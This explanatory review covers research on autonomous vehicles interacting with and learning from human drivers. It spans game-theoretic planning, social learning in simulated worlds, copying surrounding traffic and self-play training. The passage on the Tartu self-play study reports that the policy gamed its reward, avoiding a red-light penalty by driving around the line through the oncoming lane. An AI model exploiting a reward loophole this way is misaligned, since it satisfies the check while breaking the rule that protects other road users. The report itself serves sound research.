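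Even if the AV has a good model of attentive drivers, a few inattentive ones can make going first too risky. In the narrow-gap example, suppose attentive drivers always stop when the AV goes first, but a fraction q of drivers are not looking and drive on. Waiting scores 0, because the other driver takes the gap. Going first has an expected score of 3(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only when q is below 2.9%. If a crash scores −10,000 instead, which is closer to how most people would compare an injury with a short delay, q has to be below 0.03%, or about one driver in 3,300.

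The AV can reduce this risk by finding out whether the driver is paying attention. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later let the AV choose actions that test a driver's style or attention, such as inching forward at a crossroads. This worked significantly better than passively watching. A driver who brakes in response has probably seen the AV. One who doesn't may be stubborn or looking at a phone, and the AV should wait in either case.

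Inching forward is a good way for an AV to test how other drivers will respond, as long as it can stop again before it is in anybody's way. Near the end of a slip road, it may not have enough room left to do that. The result also goes out of date quickly, because a driver who braked two seconds ago may have looked down since.

Influencing other drivers can also inconvenience them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planning is starting to make AVs more aggressive. It proposes adding a penalty for inconvenience to the AV's reward, measured by how much worse off the AV's actions leave the other driver. Other researchers train AVs in simulation to value the progress of the drivers around them.

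### Estimating how selfish a driver is

A second reply is to stop assuming that every driver wants the same thing. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimate each driver's social value orientation, an angle φ that weights the driver's own reward by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ. The angle is 0° for an egoistic driver and 90° for an altruistic one. A prosocial driver, at about 45°, weighs both rewards equally, and a competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other's loss.

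For each candidate angle, the program predicts the path a driver would take and compares it with the real one, favouring the angles that fit best. It then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. Unlike the leader–follower method, this does not assume that the human will adapt to whatever the AV chooses.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. If its mean squared error in position is 1, the errors of the three game-theoretic versions were:

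| Version | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Every driver egoistic | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline gain of 25% is therefore over a baseline with no interaction. Compared with a game in which everyone is selfish, re-estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20%. Both figures are for squared error, and taking the square root to get a distance reduces the 25% gain to about 13%. That is a useful improvement, but a modest one for an AV deciding whether the car behind will leave it enough room.

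It is also doubtful that the angle measures a lasting trait. In one merge, the driver behind was egoistic at two seconds and more prosocial at five, when the car dropped back. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and became egoistic again. Here φ seems to summarise what the driver is doing at the moment, which makes it more useful for predicting the next second or two than for judging the driver's character.

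The narrow gap shows why the angle can be hard to learn. Suppose the AV is certain to wait. The human gets 3 and the AV gets 0 if the human goes, and both get 1 if the human yields. The human prefers to yield only if sin φ > 2 cos φ, which requires an angle above about 63°. Even a prosocial driver at 45° would go, because going produces 3 points in total and a standoff only 2. Selfish and fair-minded drivers therefore both go when the AV always waits, so the AV can't tell them apart from this choice. A driver who takes the gap is also not necessarily exploiting the AV.

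Schwarting and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in simulation. The AV was merging near a driver whose true angle was 80°. Its estimate of this angle, which reflects how generous the driver is, was vague until the AV approached the end of its lane and the two cars had to react to each other. The estimate then quickly became accurate, but the AV had little road left in which to use it. After the merge, the estimate drifted off again.

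Misreading an inattentive driver is harmless when the driver fails to notice the AV and keeps going, because the driver looks egoistic and the AV waits, as it should. The mistake is dangerous when a driver slows down while reading a message. That driver looks prosocial, and the AV may pull out in front of someone who has not seen it. The AV has to be protected by something other than its reading of the driver, such as a rule that it goes only if it could still avoid a collision should the driver speed up again.

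The planner in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recognises aggressive drivers, yields to them and keeps a greater distance. That is sensible in any single encounter, but it also lets a driver get priority by appearing aggressive.

### Giving drivers a reason not to push in

In the chicken example, the AV would remove the incentive to push in if it refused to yield in slightly more than 2% of encounters. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea with a real vehicle. The vehicle and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between fast and slow as they approach each other. In the equilibrium, both become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to.

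Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. Their behaviour fitted the theory well until the last metre, but only if they were assumed to mind a "crash" about as much as a three-second delay, which is far less than anyone would mind a real collision. The vehicle was very slow and carried a safety operator who could stop it, and Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass as well as contact. The operator had to make three emergency stops. In each case, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one, which suggests that the threat of a collision works poorly on people who know that something will prevent it.

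A threat of delay avoids that problem. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play an online game in which they met a simulated AV at a one-lane bridge 20 times and earned more for crossing quickly. For 18 participants, the AV always backed off. For the other 37, it followed the priority rules until someone pushed in and forced it off the bridge. In the next round, it crossed so slowly that the person earned at most 2 cents out of a possible 13. Most of those who had pushed in stopped after a few of these slow crossings, while people facing the AV that always backed off kept pushing in for far longer.

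On a real road, the driver who cut in is usually gone before the AV can respond, and may not meet it again for months. Driving slowly to punish that driver would also delay everyone behind. And people have to understand why they are being delayed. The simulated AV sounded its horn when it was punishing someone, and the researchers had the informal impression that without the horn, participants did not understand why it was behaving that way.

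### When the policy changes the traffic

All of these methods use a model of how people drive, and putting an AV on the road can make that model wrong. Engineers fit the model to recorded traffic and use it to build a driving policy. Drivers then get used to the policy and drive differently around the AV. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that, in recordings from Waymo's vehicles, drivers cut in with a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the AV and 9.57 metres in front of other cars. A model fitted only to traffic between humans would predict the larger gap.

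The researchers recommend that AVs add a buffer of at least 2 metres. But drivers may respond to this correction too, because a longer buffer is more tempting to cut into. Machine-learning theorists call this kind of problem performative prediction, because acting on a prediction changes the thing it predicts.

A simple invented model shows what can happen. Suppose the AV becomes more cautious the more close cut-ins its engineers predict, and that the share of nearby drivers who then cut in closely is

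actual rate = 10% + r × predicted rate

where r is how strongly drivers respond to the extra caution. The engineers start from human traffic and predict 10%. If r is 0.5, the AV meets 15%. They refit the model and adjust the policy, and the AV meets 17.5%, then 18.75%. The rate eventually settles at 20%, where prediction and traffic agree. If r is 1 or more, it keeps rising until something outside the model stops it.

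A policy can be poor even when the model's predictions match the traffic. If an AV were tuned as if only 4% of drivers would cut in closely, 12% would do so. The prediction would be wrong, but the share would still be lower than 20%. Repeated refitting does not reveal this, because each round compares the model only with traffic produced under the current policy. To find out, engineers would have to try different policies and see how drivers respond, which on public roads means testing a bolder AV on people who have not agreed to take part.

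Drivers also need time to notice that a policy has changed. Suppose the AV at the narrow gap has always yielded, and a software update makes it refuse 2% of the time. A driver who knew about the update would now yield, since going is worth 0.94 points and yielding 0.98. A driver who relies on past experience keeps going, and finds out only when the AV goes too. After 50 meetings with the AV, about 36% of such drivers would still not have found out. In practice, the AV would brake if it could, which protects these drivers but also confirms their belief that it will always give way.

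## Experiments on learning by watching others who do not teach

Drivers who keep going first have learned what to expect from the AV, although the AV was not trying to teach them. An AV could also learn this way, through what researchers call social learning, or improving by watching others in the same environment who pursue their own goals. Most experiments on social learning take place in small simulated worlds, where researchers can decide how good the experts being watched are and how heavily to penalize mistakes.

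### Goals in a hidden order

Ndousse and colleagues built a world called Goal Cycle to make learning alone difficult. It is a 13-by-13 grid with three identical goal tiles, which appear in new places at the start of each episode, or round of the game. An agent (a simulated player) has to keep visiting the tiles in the correct order, but nothing in the grid shows what that order is. The agent always gets a reward of +1 for the first tile it reaches. After that, it gets +1 for reaching the next tile in the order and −1.5 for reaching a wrong one.

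An agent on its first tile has two others to choose from. If it guesses, it can expect

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

Guessing therefore loses on average, and a beginner that learns from its rewards soon learns to stop after one tile. This is short-sighted because three tiles allow only two cycles, so a single guess reveals the order, and an agent that remembered it could collect +1 repeatedly for the rest of the episode. But a beginner has not yet learned to use that information, so it mostly experiences the losses. The researchers trained even the experts with a small penalty at first and raised it gradually.

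Novices then shared the grid with experts, usually two of them. The experts gained nothing by helping, and the novices earned no reward for copying itself. Each novice saw only the part of the grid near it, but it could tell which agents were doing well because agents changed from red to blue as they collected rewards and back to red after a penalty.

### Why an example can leave no trace

Many reinforcement learning programs use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy after an episode in proportion to

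Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R_t

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at time t, and R_t is the reward that followed. The term ∇ log π is the change to the network that would make that action more likely. Actions that lead to a lot of reward therefore become more common. If no reward arrives during the episode, every R_t is zero, so the sum is zero.

Suppose the only reward lies behind a locked door, and a novice watches an expert pick up a key and open the door. The novice has seen something it might never have done by chance, but it did not reach the reward itself, so the adjustment is zero and it learns nothing from the example. Methods that estimate the value of each action have a similar problem. After many episodes without reward, their estimates have all fallen to zero, and seeing an open door produces no error to correct.

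The argument applies less literally to Goal Cycle, where the first tile always gives a reward. A novice there does get adjustments, but it mostly learns from them to visit one tile and stop.

Ndousse and colleagues' remedy was to make the network predict what the agent would see next. Training then also reduces the average prediction error,

J = (1/T) Σ |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

where s_{t+1} is the next view, ŝ_{t+1} is the prediction, and T is the length of the episode. When an expert is in view, the network cannot predict well unless it captures how the expert moves. Watching the expert therefore changes the network even when no reward arrives. This added loss (the quantity that training reduces) does not force the novice to copy anyone. It makes the expert's behaviour available to the policy, and the rewards determine whether following the expert is worthwhile.

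### Following the expert, but only after it has paid

The researchers ran each type of learner five times from different random starting points. Every novice that trained alone, with or without the added loss, ended with a total reward of 1, as did every novice that trained among experts without the added loss. Novices that had both the experts and the added loss either did very well or failed to learn at all, and most scored higher than the experts. They also beat imitation learners that had direct access to what the experts saw and did.

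The novices could beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties, then following once the order was clear. When the researchers removed the penalty, novices had no reason to wait and did not learn to rely on the experts.

Novices that trained among imperfect experts did better than novices that trained alone, but surpassed the experts in only one run in five.

The researchers then moved the learners, without further training, to three unfamiliar worlds that had their own experts: a version with four tiles and six possible orders, a set of four rooms, and a maze. The social learners did better there than agents trained alone or by imitation. They had learned how to use an expert, which carries over to new worlds better than any particular route. The original experts did badly with four tiles, repeatedly taking penalties for the wrong order. In the maze,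 the social learners kept their advantage even when two agents that moved at random joined the experts.

In one run that the researchers examined closely, the novice first learned to explore by itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to depend on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. An AV with the same habit might cross a busy junction smoothly behind other cars but hesitate at an empty one. The researchers then changed the training from that point on, so that the novice spent 75% of its episodes alone and 25% with experts. This solved the problem, and the novice did well with or without experts. It even outperformed agents that had only trained alone, since they had never discovered the correct strategy. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not explore other mixtures thoroughly.

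Driving breaks several of the assumptions that made this work. In Goal Cycle, the correct order was the same for everyone, so an expert's route was also a good route for the novice. Drivers are going to different places, and the researchers left experts with different goals to future work. Simulations by Keßler and colleagues hint at what might happen when this assumption fails. In one of them, the researchers swapped the values of two rewards after the expert had left, so some of the learners' knowledge was out of date. Nearly all the learners did worse at first. Those with an internal map of the grid recovered, but an AV would have to recover while driving in traffic.

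Cars also give no visible sign, such as turning blue, that their drivers are doing well. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend without crashing looks more successful than the careful driver behind, and arrives earlier.

Unlike cars on a road, the agents in the grid could also pass through each other, and a goal tile gave the second visitor the same reward as the first. An AV that waits for another driver to test a gap in traffic may learn that the gap was safe, but the other car will then have taken it.

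### A larger world where watching did not help

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tested social learning in a game modelled on Minecraft. Agents gather materials, make tools, find food and fight off monsters, and they earn a point for each of 22 achievements. The researchers placed a new agent among trained experts. For comparison, they made the experts invisible to some learners, who could still use any tools the experts left behind.

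| Condition | Mean achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Experts invisible | 15.44 |
| Experts visible | 14.44 |
| Experts visible, with the added loss | 15.44 |
| Experts visible for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |
| Experts visible for the first 50 steps, with the added loss | 15.12 |
| The expert's own score | 15.84 |

The researchers summarise this with a cultural transmission score,

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

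where A_full, A_half and A_solo are the learner's achievements when it sees the experts throughout, for the first 50 steps or never, and E is the expert's score. The paper's text and its table caption disagree about which result belongs to which learner. Working it out from the averages gives −0.056 without the added loss and −0.010 with it, which matches the text. The uncertainty is about 0.08 either way, so watching the experts made no measurable difference.

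However, the learners had little to gain from these experts. An agent that could not see the experts already reached 15.44 achievements, and the expert reached 15.84. Even a learner that matched the expert by watching would have scored only 0.025, well within the uncertainty. The experiment is decent evidence that watching did not lift learners far above their experts, though it had in Goal Cycle, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

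Ye and colleagues suggest a different explanation: the agents drifted apart and were often out of each other's sight. When the researchers rewarded agents for staying close together, the agents did so but achieved less, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer materials. The added loss also covered only the other players, unlike the original, because making agents predict their whole surroundings had hurt their performance.

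The agents benefited from each other without imitation. In a separate test with four beginners, the agents chose crafting tables that another agent had built. They did this more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% if they had picked tables at random.

The two experiments are compatible if watching helps most when learning alone fails. An AV can practise staying in its lane by itself, so watching an expert may add little. But it can't learn who usually goes first at a particular narrow bridge by practising alone, because that convention exists only in what local drivers do.

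### Deciding who is worth watching

A learner on a real road does not know in advance which drivers are competent or which share its goals. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*. A learner chooses repeatedly among several options, usually ten, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. It sees which options other agents choose, but not whether they are rewarded.

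The learner uses its own winnings to estimate how likely each option is to be the best. It also tracks how often each of the other agents picks each option. For every agent, it then gives each option a the weight

(own belief that a is best) × (how often the agent picks a)^(1/c)

where a larger c gives more influence to the learner's own experience. The sum of these weights measures how well the agent's habits fit what the learner has found out for itself. The learner follows the agent with the highest sum, or relies on its own beliefs if they score higher.

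Suppose there are three options, c is 0.5, and the learner's beliefs are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. An agent that picks A 80% of the time and the other two 10% each scores

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.325

An agent that favours C just as strongly scores 0.136. The learner's own beliefs score 0.160 under the same formula, so the learner follows the first agent and ignores the second.

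In the experiments, the learner did about as well as it would have done alone when its only companion chose at random or always picked the worst option. An earlier method that trusts other agents by default did badly with the same companions. The learner did better than it would have alone when it could watch another beginner, even one that used a weaker learning method. When a real expert was present, the earlier method tended to do better than the researchers' more cautious one, at least before they adjusted their own method's settings.

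This is a promising answer to the problem of bad examples, but it depends on the learner having experience of its own. The learner here made up to 2,000 choices in most runs, and a bad choice meant, at worst, a missed payout. An AV cannot try risky gaps in traffic hundreds of times to learn which drivers judge gaps well, because a bad choice could cause a crash. Mirzaei and colleagues mention driving as an application, but leave tasks that involve sequences of decisions to future work.

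### Copying drivers who all do the same thing

A simpler way to choose whom to follow is to look for agreement among drivers. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of an AV that does not know to pull over for an ambulance. The drivers around it do know, and they all move to the right. The AV could try to infer their reason, but it would fail if its software did not include ambulances as a possible reason. It can still move to the right by copying them.

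Their AV plans its movements by maximising

R_c = R − β Σ_i Σ_j d(μ_ij, ψ_i) / σ²_ij

R is the AV's ordinary reward for driving well. ψ_i is one aspect of its planned movement, such as how far it will travel or turn in the next moment, and μ_ij is the average of that aspect among a group j of other cars. The groups are the cars nearby, the cars in the AV's lane, and the cars that have passed through the AV's current position. The function d measures how far apart ψ_i and μ_ij are, σ²_ij is the variance within the group, and β sets how much copying matters overall.

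Dividing by the variance makes the AV copy only what the drivers have in common. If three cars travel at 29, 30 and 31 metres per second, the variance of their speeds is 1. If they travel at 20, 30 and 40, the variance is 100. The average is 30 in both cases, but the pull towards it is 100 times stronger in the first. If the cars travel at similar speeds but steer in different directions, the AV matches their speed and chooses its own direction.

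The researchers tested this in four simulated scenes:

- A stalled car blocks the lane, and the AV cannot detect it. The ordinary AV crashes. The copying AV swerves, because every car before it swerved at that spot.
- An ambulance approaches, and the copying AV moves over with everybody else.
- All the other drivers exceed the speed limit. The copying AV speeds up too, though not quite to their speed.
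- Three cars ahead leave the motorway, and the copying AV follows them down the wrong exit.

They also added random variation to the swerving cars' paths. The AV coped with a little variation, but with enough of it, the AV no longer picked up the swerve, and it hit the stalled car.

People who watched videos preferred the copying AV, even though it took the wrong exit. A second study left out the stalled car, so neither AV crashed, and 83% of participants still said they would rather ride in the copying one. The reported statistics imply that each study had only 12 participants, and they were judging videos of a simulation. The results are some evidence of what people find acceptable, but very little evidence about safety.

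The algorithm assumes that the AV knows the exact position, heading and speed of every other car. This assumption is awkward in the stalled-car case, where the AV has to miss one vehicle completely while observing all the others perfectly.

When other drivers are wrong, copying them can lead to worse errors than taking the wrong exit. As the variance approaches zero, the penalty for not copying grows without limit, and Landolfi and Dragan chose β so that copying would outweigh the ordinary reward when agreement was strong. Suppose three cars follow each other closely through a light that has just turned red. They agree almost perfectly, so the AV might go through as well, even if its ordinary reward penalizes running red lights. A limit on the copying term would help, as would hard rules that copying could not override.

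Agreement among drivers can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If each driver is following the car in front, three cars that do the same thing reflect only one decision. The problem would get worse if some of the cars were AVs running the same algorithm.

### Treating a driver's braking as evidence

An AV can learn from what other drivers do without copying them. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) consider an AV driving beside a car that blocks its view of the kerb. If that car brakes, a pedestrian may be about to cross. The AV applies Bayes' rule, as in goal inference, but here it updates the probability that a pedestrian is there. It estimates how likely a driver is to brake with and without a pedestrian present, using a model of drivers' preferences learned from recorded driving.

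Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AV starts with a 5% chance that a pedestrian is there. An attentive driver brakes 90% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 5% of the time when there isn't. If the driver brakes, the chance of a pedestrian rises to about 49%, which is enough reason to slow down. If the driver keeps going, it falls to about 0.6%.

The researchers simulated this scene with three planners. The first ignored the possibility of a hidden pedestrian and failed to yield, even though it braked hard once the pedestrian came into view. The second always assumed that a pedestrian was there, so it slowed down even when the crossing was empty. The third used the other driver's behaviour, and it prepared to stop when there was a pedestrian and kept its speed when there was not.

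That is a good result for one scene, but the simulated driver could see the pedestrian and reacted sensibly. Sun and colleagues assume that the AV knows what drivers care about and that drivers usually do what is best for them given what they see. They did not test a driver who was looking at a phone.

An inattentive driver is most dangerous when they fail to brake, because the AV may take this as evidence that the crossing is empty. Suppose one driver in five is not looking and is no more likely to brake for a pedestrian than for an empty crossing. When the car beside the AV keeps going, the true chance of a pedestrian is then about 1.5%, not the 0.6% the AV would calculate if it assumed every driver was looking. The planner treats any possibility below a chosen threshold as zero and drops the safety constraints that go with it. With a threshold of 1%, the AV would stop allowing for a pedestrian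 when it should still be watching for one. False braking is much less serious because it only makes the AV slow down unnecessarily.

Including inattentive drivers in the model would correct the calculation if the AV had a reasonable estimate of how common they are. Drivers also react to each other. *Social Occlusion Inference with Vectorized Representation for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which presents a method for inferring what lies in hidden areas from the behaviour of other road users, notes that earlier methods of this kind often neglect these reactions.

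### Training on every car in view

The methods so far use other drivers' behaviour as the AV encounters it, but engineers can also record that behaviour and use it as training data. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a policy entirely from traffic-camera recordings. They used the recordings to build a model of how traffic develops, then trained the policy inside that model. To limit covariate shift, they penalised the policy for entering situations where the model's predictions were uncertain.

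An AV's sensors also record many other drivers. Chen and Krähenbühl (2022), in *Learning from All Vehicles*, point out that a car collecting data may rarely be in danger itself but will record other cars that are. Their system learns to drive from that car's path and the paths of all the vehicles near it.

This is hard because the recording does not include what the other driver saw, how they used the pedals and steering wheel, or where they were going. To make up for the missing view, the system turns its sensor data into a map-like picture that looks much the same whichever vehicle is at the centre. It replaces pedal and steering inputs with a list of the vehicle's future positions, which are visible from outside.

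For the missing destination, the system predicts a path for each possible command, such as turning left, and trains on whichever prediction came closest to what the driver did:

loss = min over c of ‖y − M(f, c)‖

Here y is the driver's actual path, and M(f, c) is the path predicted from the surroundings f under command c. This is a crude way to infer a goal after the fact. It works well enough for a left turn, which is obvious once it has happened, but it cannot identify giving way because that is not one of the commands.

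The system came first on the public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving score of 61.85 against 36.79 for the next entry. That lead is poor evidence for learning from other vehicles, because the system differed from its rivals in many other ways. The researchers tested the effect more directly by training one version only on the recording car's own driving. In local tests, that version completed 84.8% of its routes on average, compared with 91.6% for the full system. Each figure comes from three runs and varies by more than five points, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. Other parts of the design mattered more. For example, removing the stage that refines the planned path cut the driving score in the same tests from 45.2 to 12.7.

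Training on vehicles within 5 metres gave about the same driving score as training on those within 15 metres, and extending the range to 25 metres lowered the score. Chen and Krähenbühl think this is because distant vehicles look too different in the sensor data.

In the first stage of training, the simulator gives the planner privileged information: the true positions of all vehicles and the true layout of the road. The system later learns to work from cameras and laser sensors. The other drivers are simulated too, so the test does not show what would happen if the system learned from tired, drunk or careless people. Even in simulation, the full system hit other vehicles about 0.9 times per kilometre in the local tests, and the researchers wrote that it would most likely cause accidents on real roads.

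Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, took the idea to recordings of real traffic. They used nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In much of such data the recording car does something dull, like waiting at a red light, while other cars turn or change lanes around it. The method adds some of those cars to the training data as if they were expert drivers. It favours cars that turn a lot, choosing car i with a probability proportional to

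exp(h_i / τ)

where h_i is the sum of all the car's changes in heading and τ sets how selective the method is. If τ is 0.5 and headings are in radians, a car that makes a right-angle turn is about 23 times as likely to be chosen as one that goes straight.

With the extra cars, a planner trained on 10% of the original data performed about as well as one trained on all of it, and had fewer collisions. This suggests that data from the drivers around an AV can replace much expensive data collection. The gain was less clear with only 1,000 training scenes. One setting raised the overall score from 58.6 to 60.3 and left the collision score almost unchanged. A more selective setting improved the collision score from 83.0 to 85.9 but lowered the overall score to 57.2.

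This method needs less privileged information than a simulator supplies, but it still needs reliable tracks of other cars. Sonmez and colleagues therefore discard any car that was not visible throughout the scene or that went more than 50 metres from the recording car. They also have to estimate each car's details, such as the distance between its axles. The training data also lack anything the other driver could see but the recording car could not.

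None of these filters checks whether the driver drove well. A distracted driver who drifts out of the lane and jerks back changes heading more than a careful driver who stays in the middle, so the method is more likely to choose the distracted one as an expert. If most drivers are competent, a few bad examples may do little harm, and some will contain useful recoveries. A habit that most drivers share, such as following too closely, is a bigger problem because no filter based on unusual movement will remove it.

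Selecting by heading also leaves out much of what an AV needs to learn about merging. A driver who slows down to let someone in from a slip road barely turns the wheel, so this method hardly distinguishes that driver from one who noticed nothing.

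## Policies trained by driving among copies of themselves

Learning from surrounding traffic requires recordings of drivers worth copying, and those recordings must include the behaviour that matters. Self-play needs no such recordings, because copies of the policy drive the other vehicles in the simulation and all of them learn without a teacher.

### How self-play works

Engineers start with a road map and a neural network that acts at random. Training then repeats four steps:

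1. The simulator places cars on the map and gives each one a destination.
2. Several times a second, the same network chooses an action for every car. For each car, it uses only what that car could observe, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It does not know where the others are going.
3. Each car collects its own reward, for example for reaching its destination, and loses some if it crashes.
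4. The training program makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and actions that turned out worse less likely. Every car then drives with the adjusted network.

At first the cars crash constantly. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the cars face harder problems that nobody had to design. The policy also practices recovering from its own mistakes. Simulated driving is also very cheap.

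Most self-play driving policies take as input a clean list of nearby vehicles and lanes, which real sensors do not supply. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera-like images.

### Two rules that work equally well

Self-play produced superhuman programs for games such as chess and Go. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and Cornelisse and colleagues explain that a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Drivers have separate goals but also have to coordinate, and they can often do so in more than one way.

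Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment. If both give way to the right, or both give way to the left, one goes and the other waits, so either rule works among copies of the same policy. A policy that learned in self-play to give way to the left might never collide with its copies, but it would mishandle every such meeting with a human driver in a city where people give way to the right. When the human came from the AV's right, both cars would go, and when the human came from its left, both would wait.

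Chance can decide which rule emerges. If the untrained policy happens to give way to cars on the left slightly more often than to cars on the right, a car with another on its right can go a little more safely, so the policy learns to go more often in that position. That makes giving way to the left even more worthwhile, and the small initial difference grows.

Engineers can prevent some of these chance results of training through the map and the reward. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its policies keep to the left where traffic drives on the left, although they were trained without any examples of human driving. The maps record which way each lane runs, and the reward penalises driving against it. But maps do not record informal customs, such as who usually goes first at a narrow bridge.

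### GigaFlow's scale and variety

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, scaled up the method with a simulator called GigaFlow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to under $8,000 for the full run.

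The policy needed much of that experience to learn to merge. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After about a billion simulated steps, cars drove forward and avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. Cars further across began to merge at around 5 billion steps, and every car merged reliably only after 100 billion, or about 90 million km. The training program discarded about 80% of the policy's experience because it had turned out much as expected and so contributed little to skills like merging.

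GigaFlow's main protection against narrow conventions was variety. Each car received its own reward settings. For a collision at a speed of v metres per second, a car lost

α + 0.1 × v

where the program drew α at random between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash therefore cost one car 1 point and another 4, while reaching a destination earned 1. Other random settings affected how much a car minded running a red light, braking hard or driving against the traffic. Each car's settings were an input to its own decisions but hidden from everyone else, so the policy could not count on an approaching car to mind a crash.

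The researchers also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally did not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. These drivers resemble incompetent ones on real roads, where rules about who goes first do not protect a car from a driver who has not seen it. The researchers included them to train a driver that can stay safe without others' cooperation.

In a separate long test, cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. The researchers compare this with American drivers, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures measure very different things. The test cars were all copies of one policy, set to drive safely, and they met only each other. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and gave the traffic lights normal timing. The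 result shows that self-play can produce drivers that coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but a private convention would cause no trouble among copies that share it.

The same policy beat the best earlier results on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8 out of 100, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed these collisions and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others came from unavoidable moves by the surrounding traffic or from scenes that began with vehicles overlapping.

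In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start from recorded positions, and versions of the IDM formula then control how they move, so the paper's description of the policy as driving amid human drivers is generous. The results are good evidence that the policy can cope with traffic that is not a copy of itself, but they don't show how it would perform among human drivers.

### Who goes first in Tartu

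In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed much of GigaFlow's method, using a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a self-play policy. They then examined which traffic rules the policy had learned.

In 63 staged conflicts at junctions and roundabouts, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The two cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. With so few cases, that is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

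When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and repeated all 63 conflicts, a different car gave way in only one. The policy evidently had a consistent way to settle the order, perhaps from the cars' speeds and positions. This worked well between copies, but it wasn't the rule that people in Tartu use.

The reward did not favour following that rule. The researchers did not penalise crossing the line, both because a driver may cross it without stopping when nobody is coming and because they had not found a general way to detect whether a car had given way. Two copies of the policy could have used the line to decide which goes first, but anything else both could observe would have worked equally well.

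A driver on the main road would expect the AV to wait. Whether it would pull out anyway depends on how it responds when the other car does not slow down. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations in the CARLA simulator, where other programs drove the surrounding cars. The policy had nobody to give way to in 62% of cases, gave way but stopped in the wrong place in 24%, and failed to stop and created a dangerous situation in the remaining 14%. So the policy often adapts to a car that keeps coming, but not reliably enough for a real junction.

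The policy also found a loophole at traffic lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

#### Relying on the other car

As in GigaFlow, the Tartu cars had random penalties for colliding, here with a weight between 0 and 1. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved a car whose weight was below 0.1. If cars meet at random, about 19% of pairs would include one:

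1 − 0.9² = 0.19

Such cars were therefore heavily over-represented in crashes. How much the other car stood to lose made little difference. The researchers suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers, and that one careful driver has a limited ability to prevent one.

That is surely part of the explanation. The careful cars may also have learned to rely on others to help avoid crashes, since most of the cars they met would try to do so. The 49% figure does not distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for an AV. More training with reckless drivers could correct a policy that relies too much on others, but it could not help a car that has no escape route.

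Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. They list this as a likely reason for the gap between their scores and GigaFlow's, along with the loophole at traffic lights and the disregard of stop signs. In CARLA, the policy sometimes moved out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and then neither moved to clear the way. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures the researchers reviewed, the policy moved into the lane of another vehicle, which hit it from the side or behind, whereas a copy of the policy might have made room.

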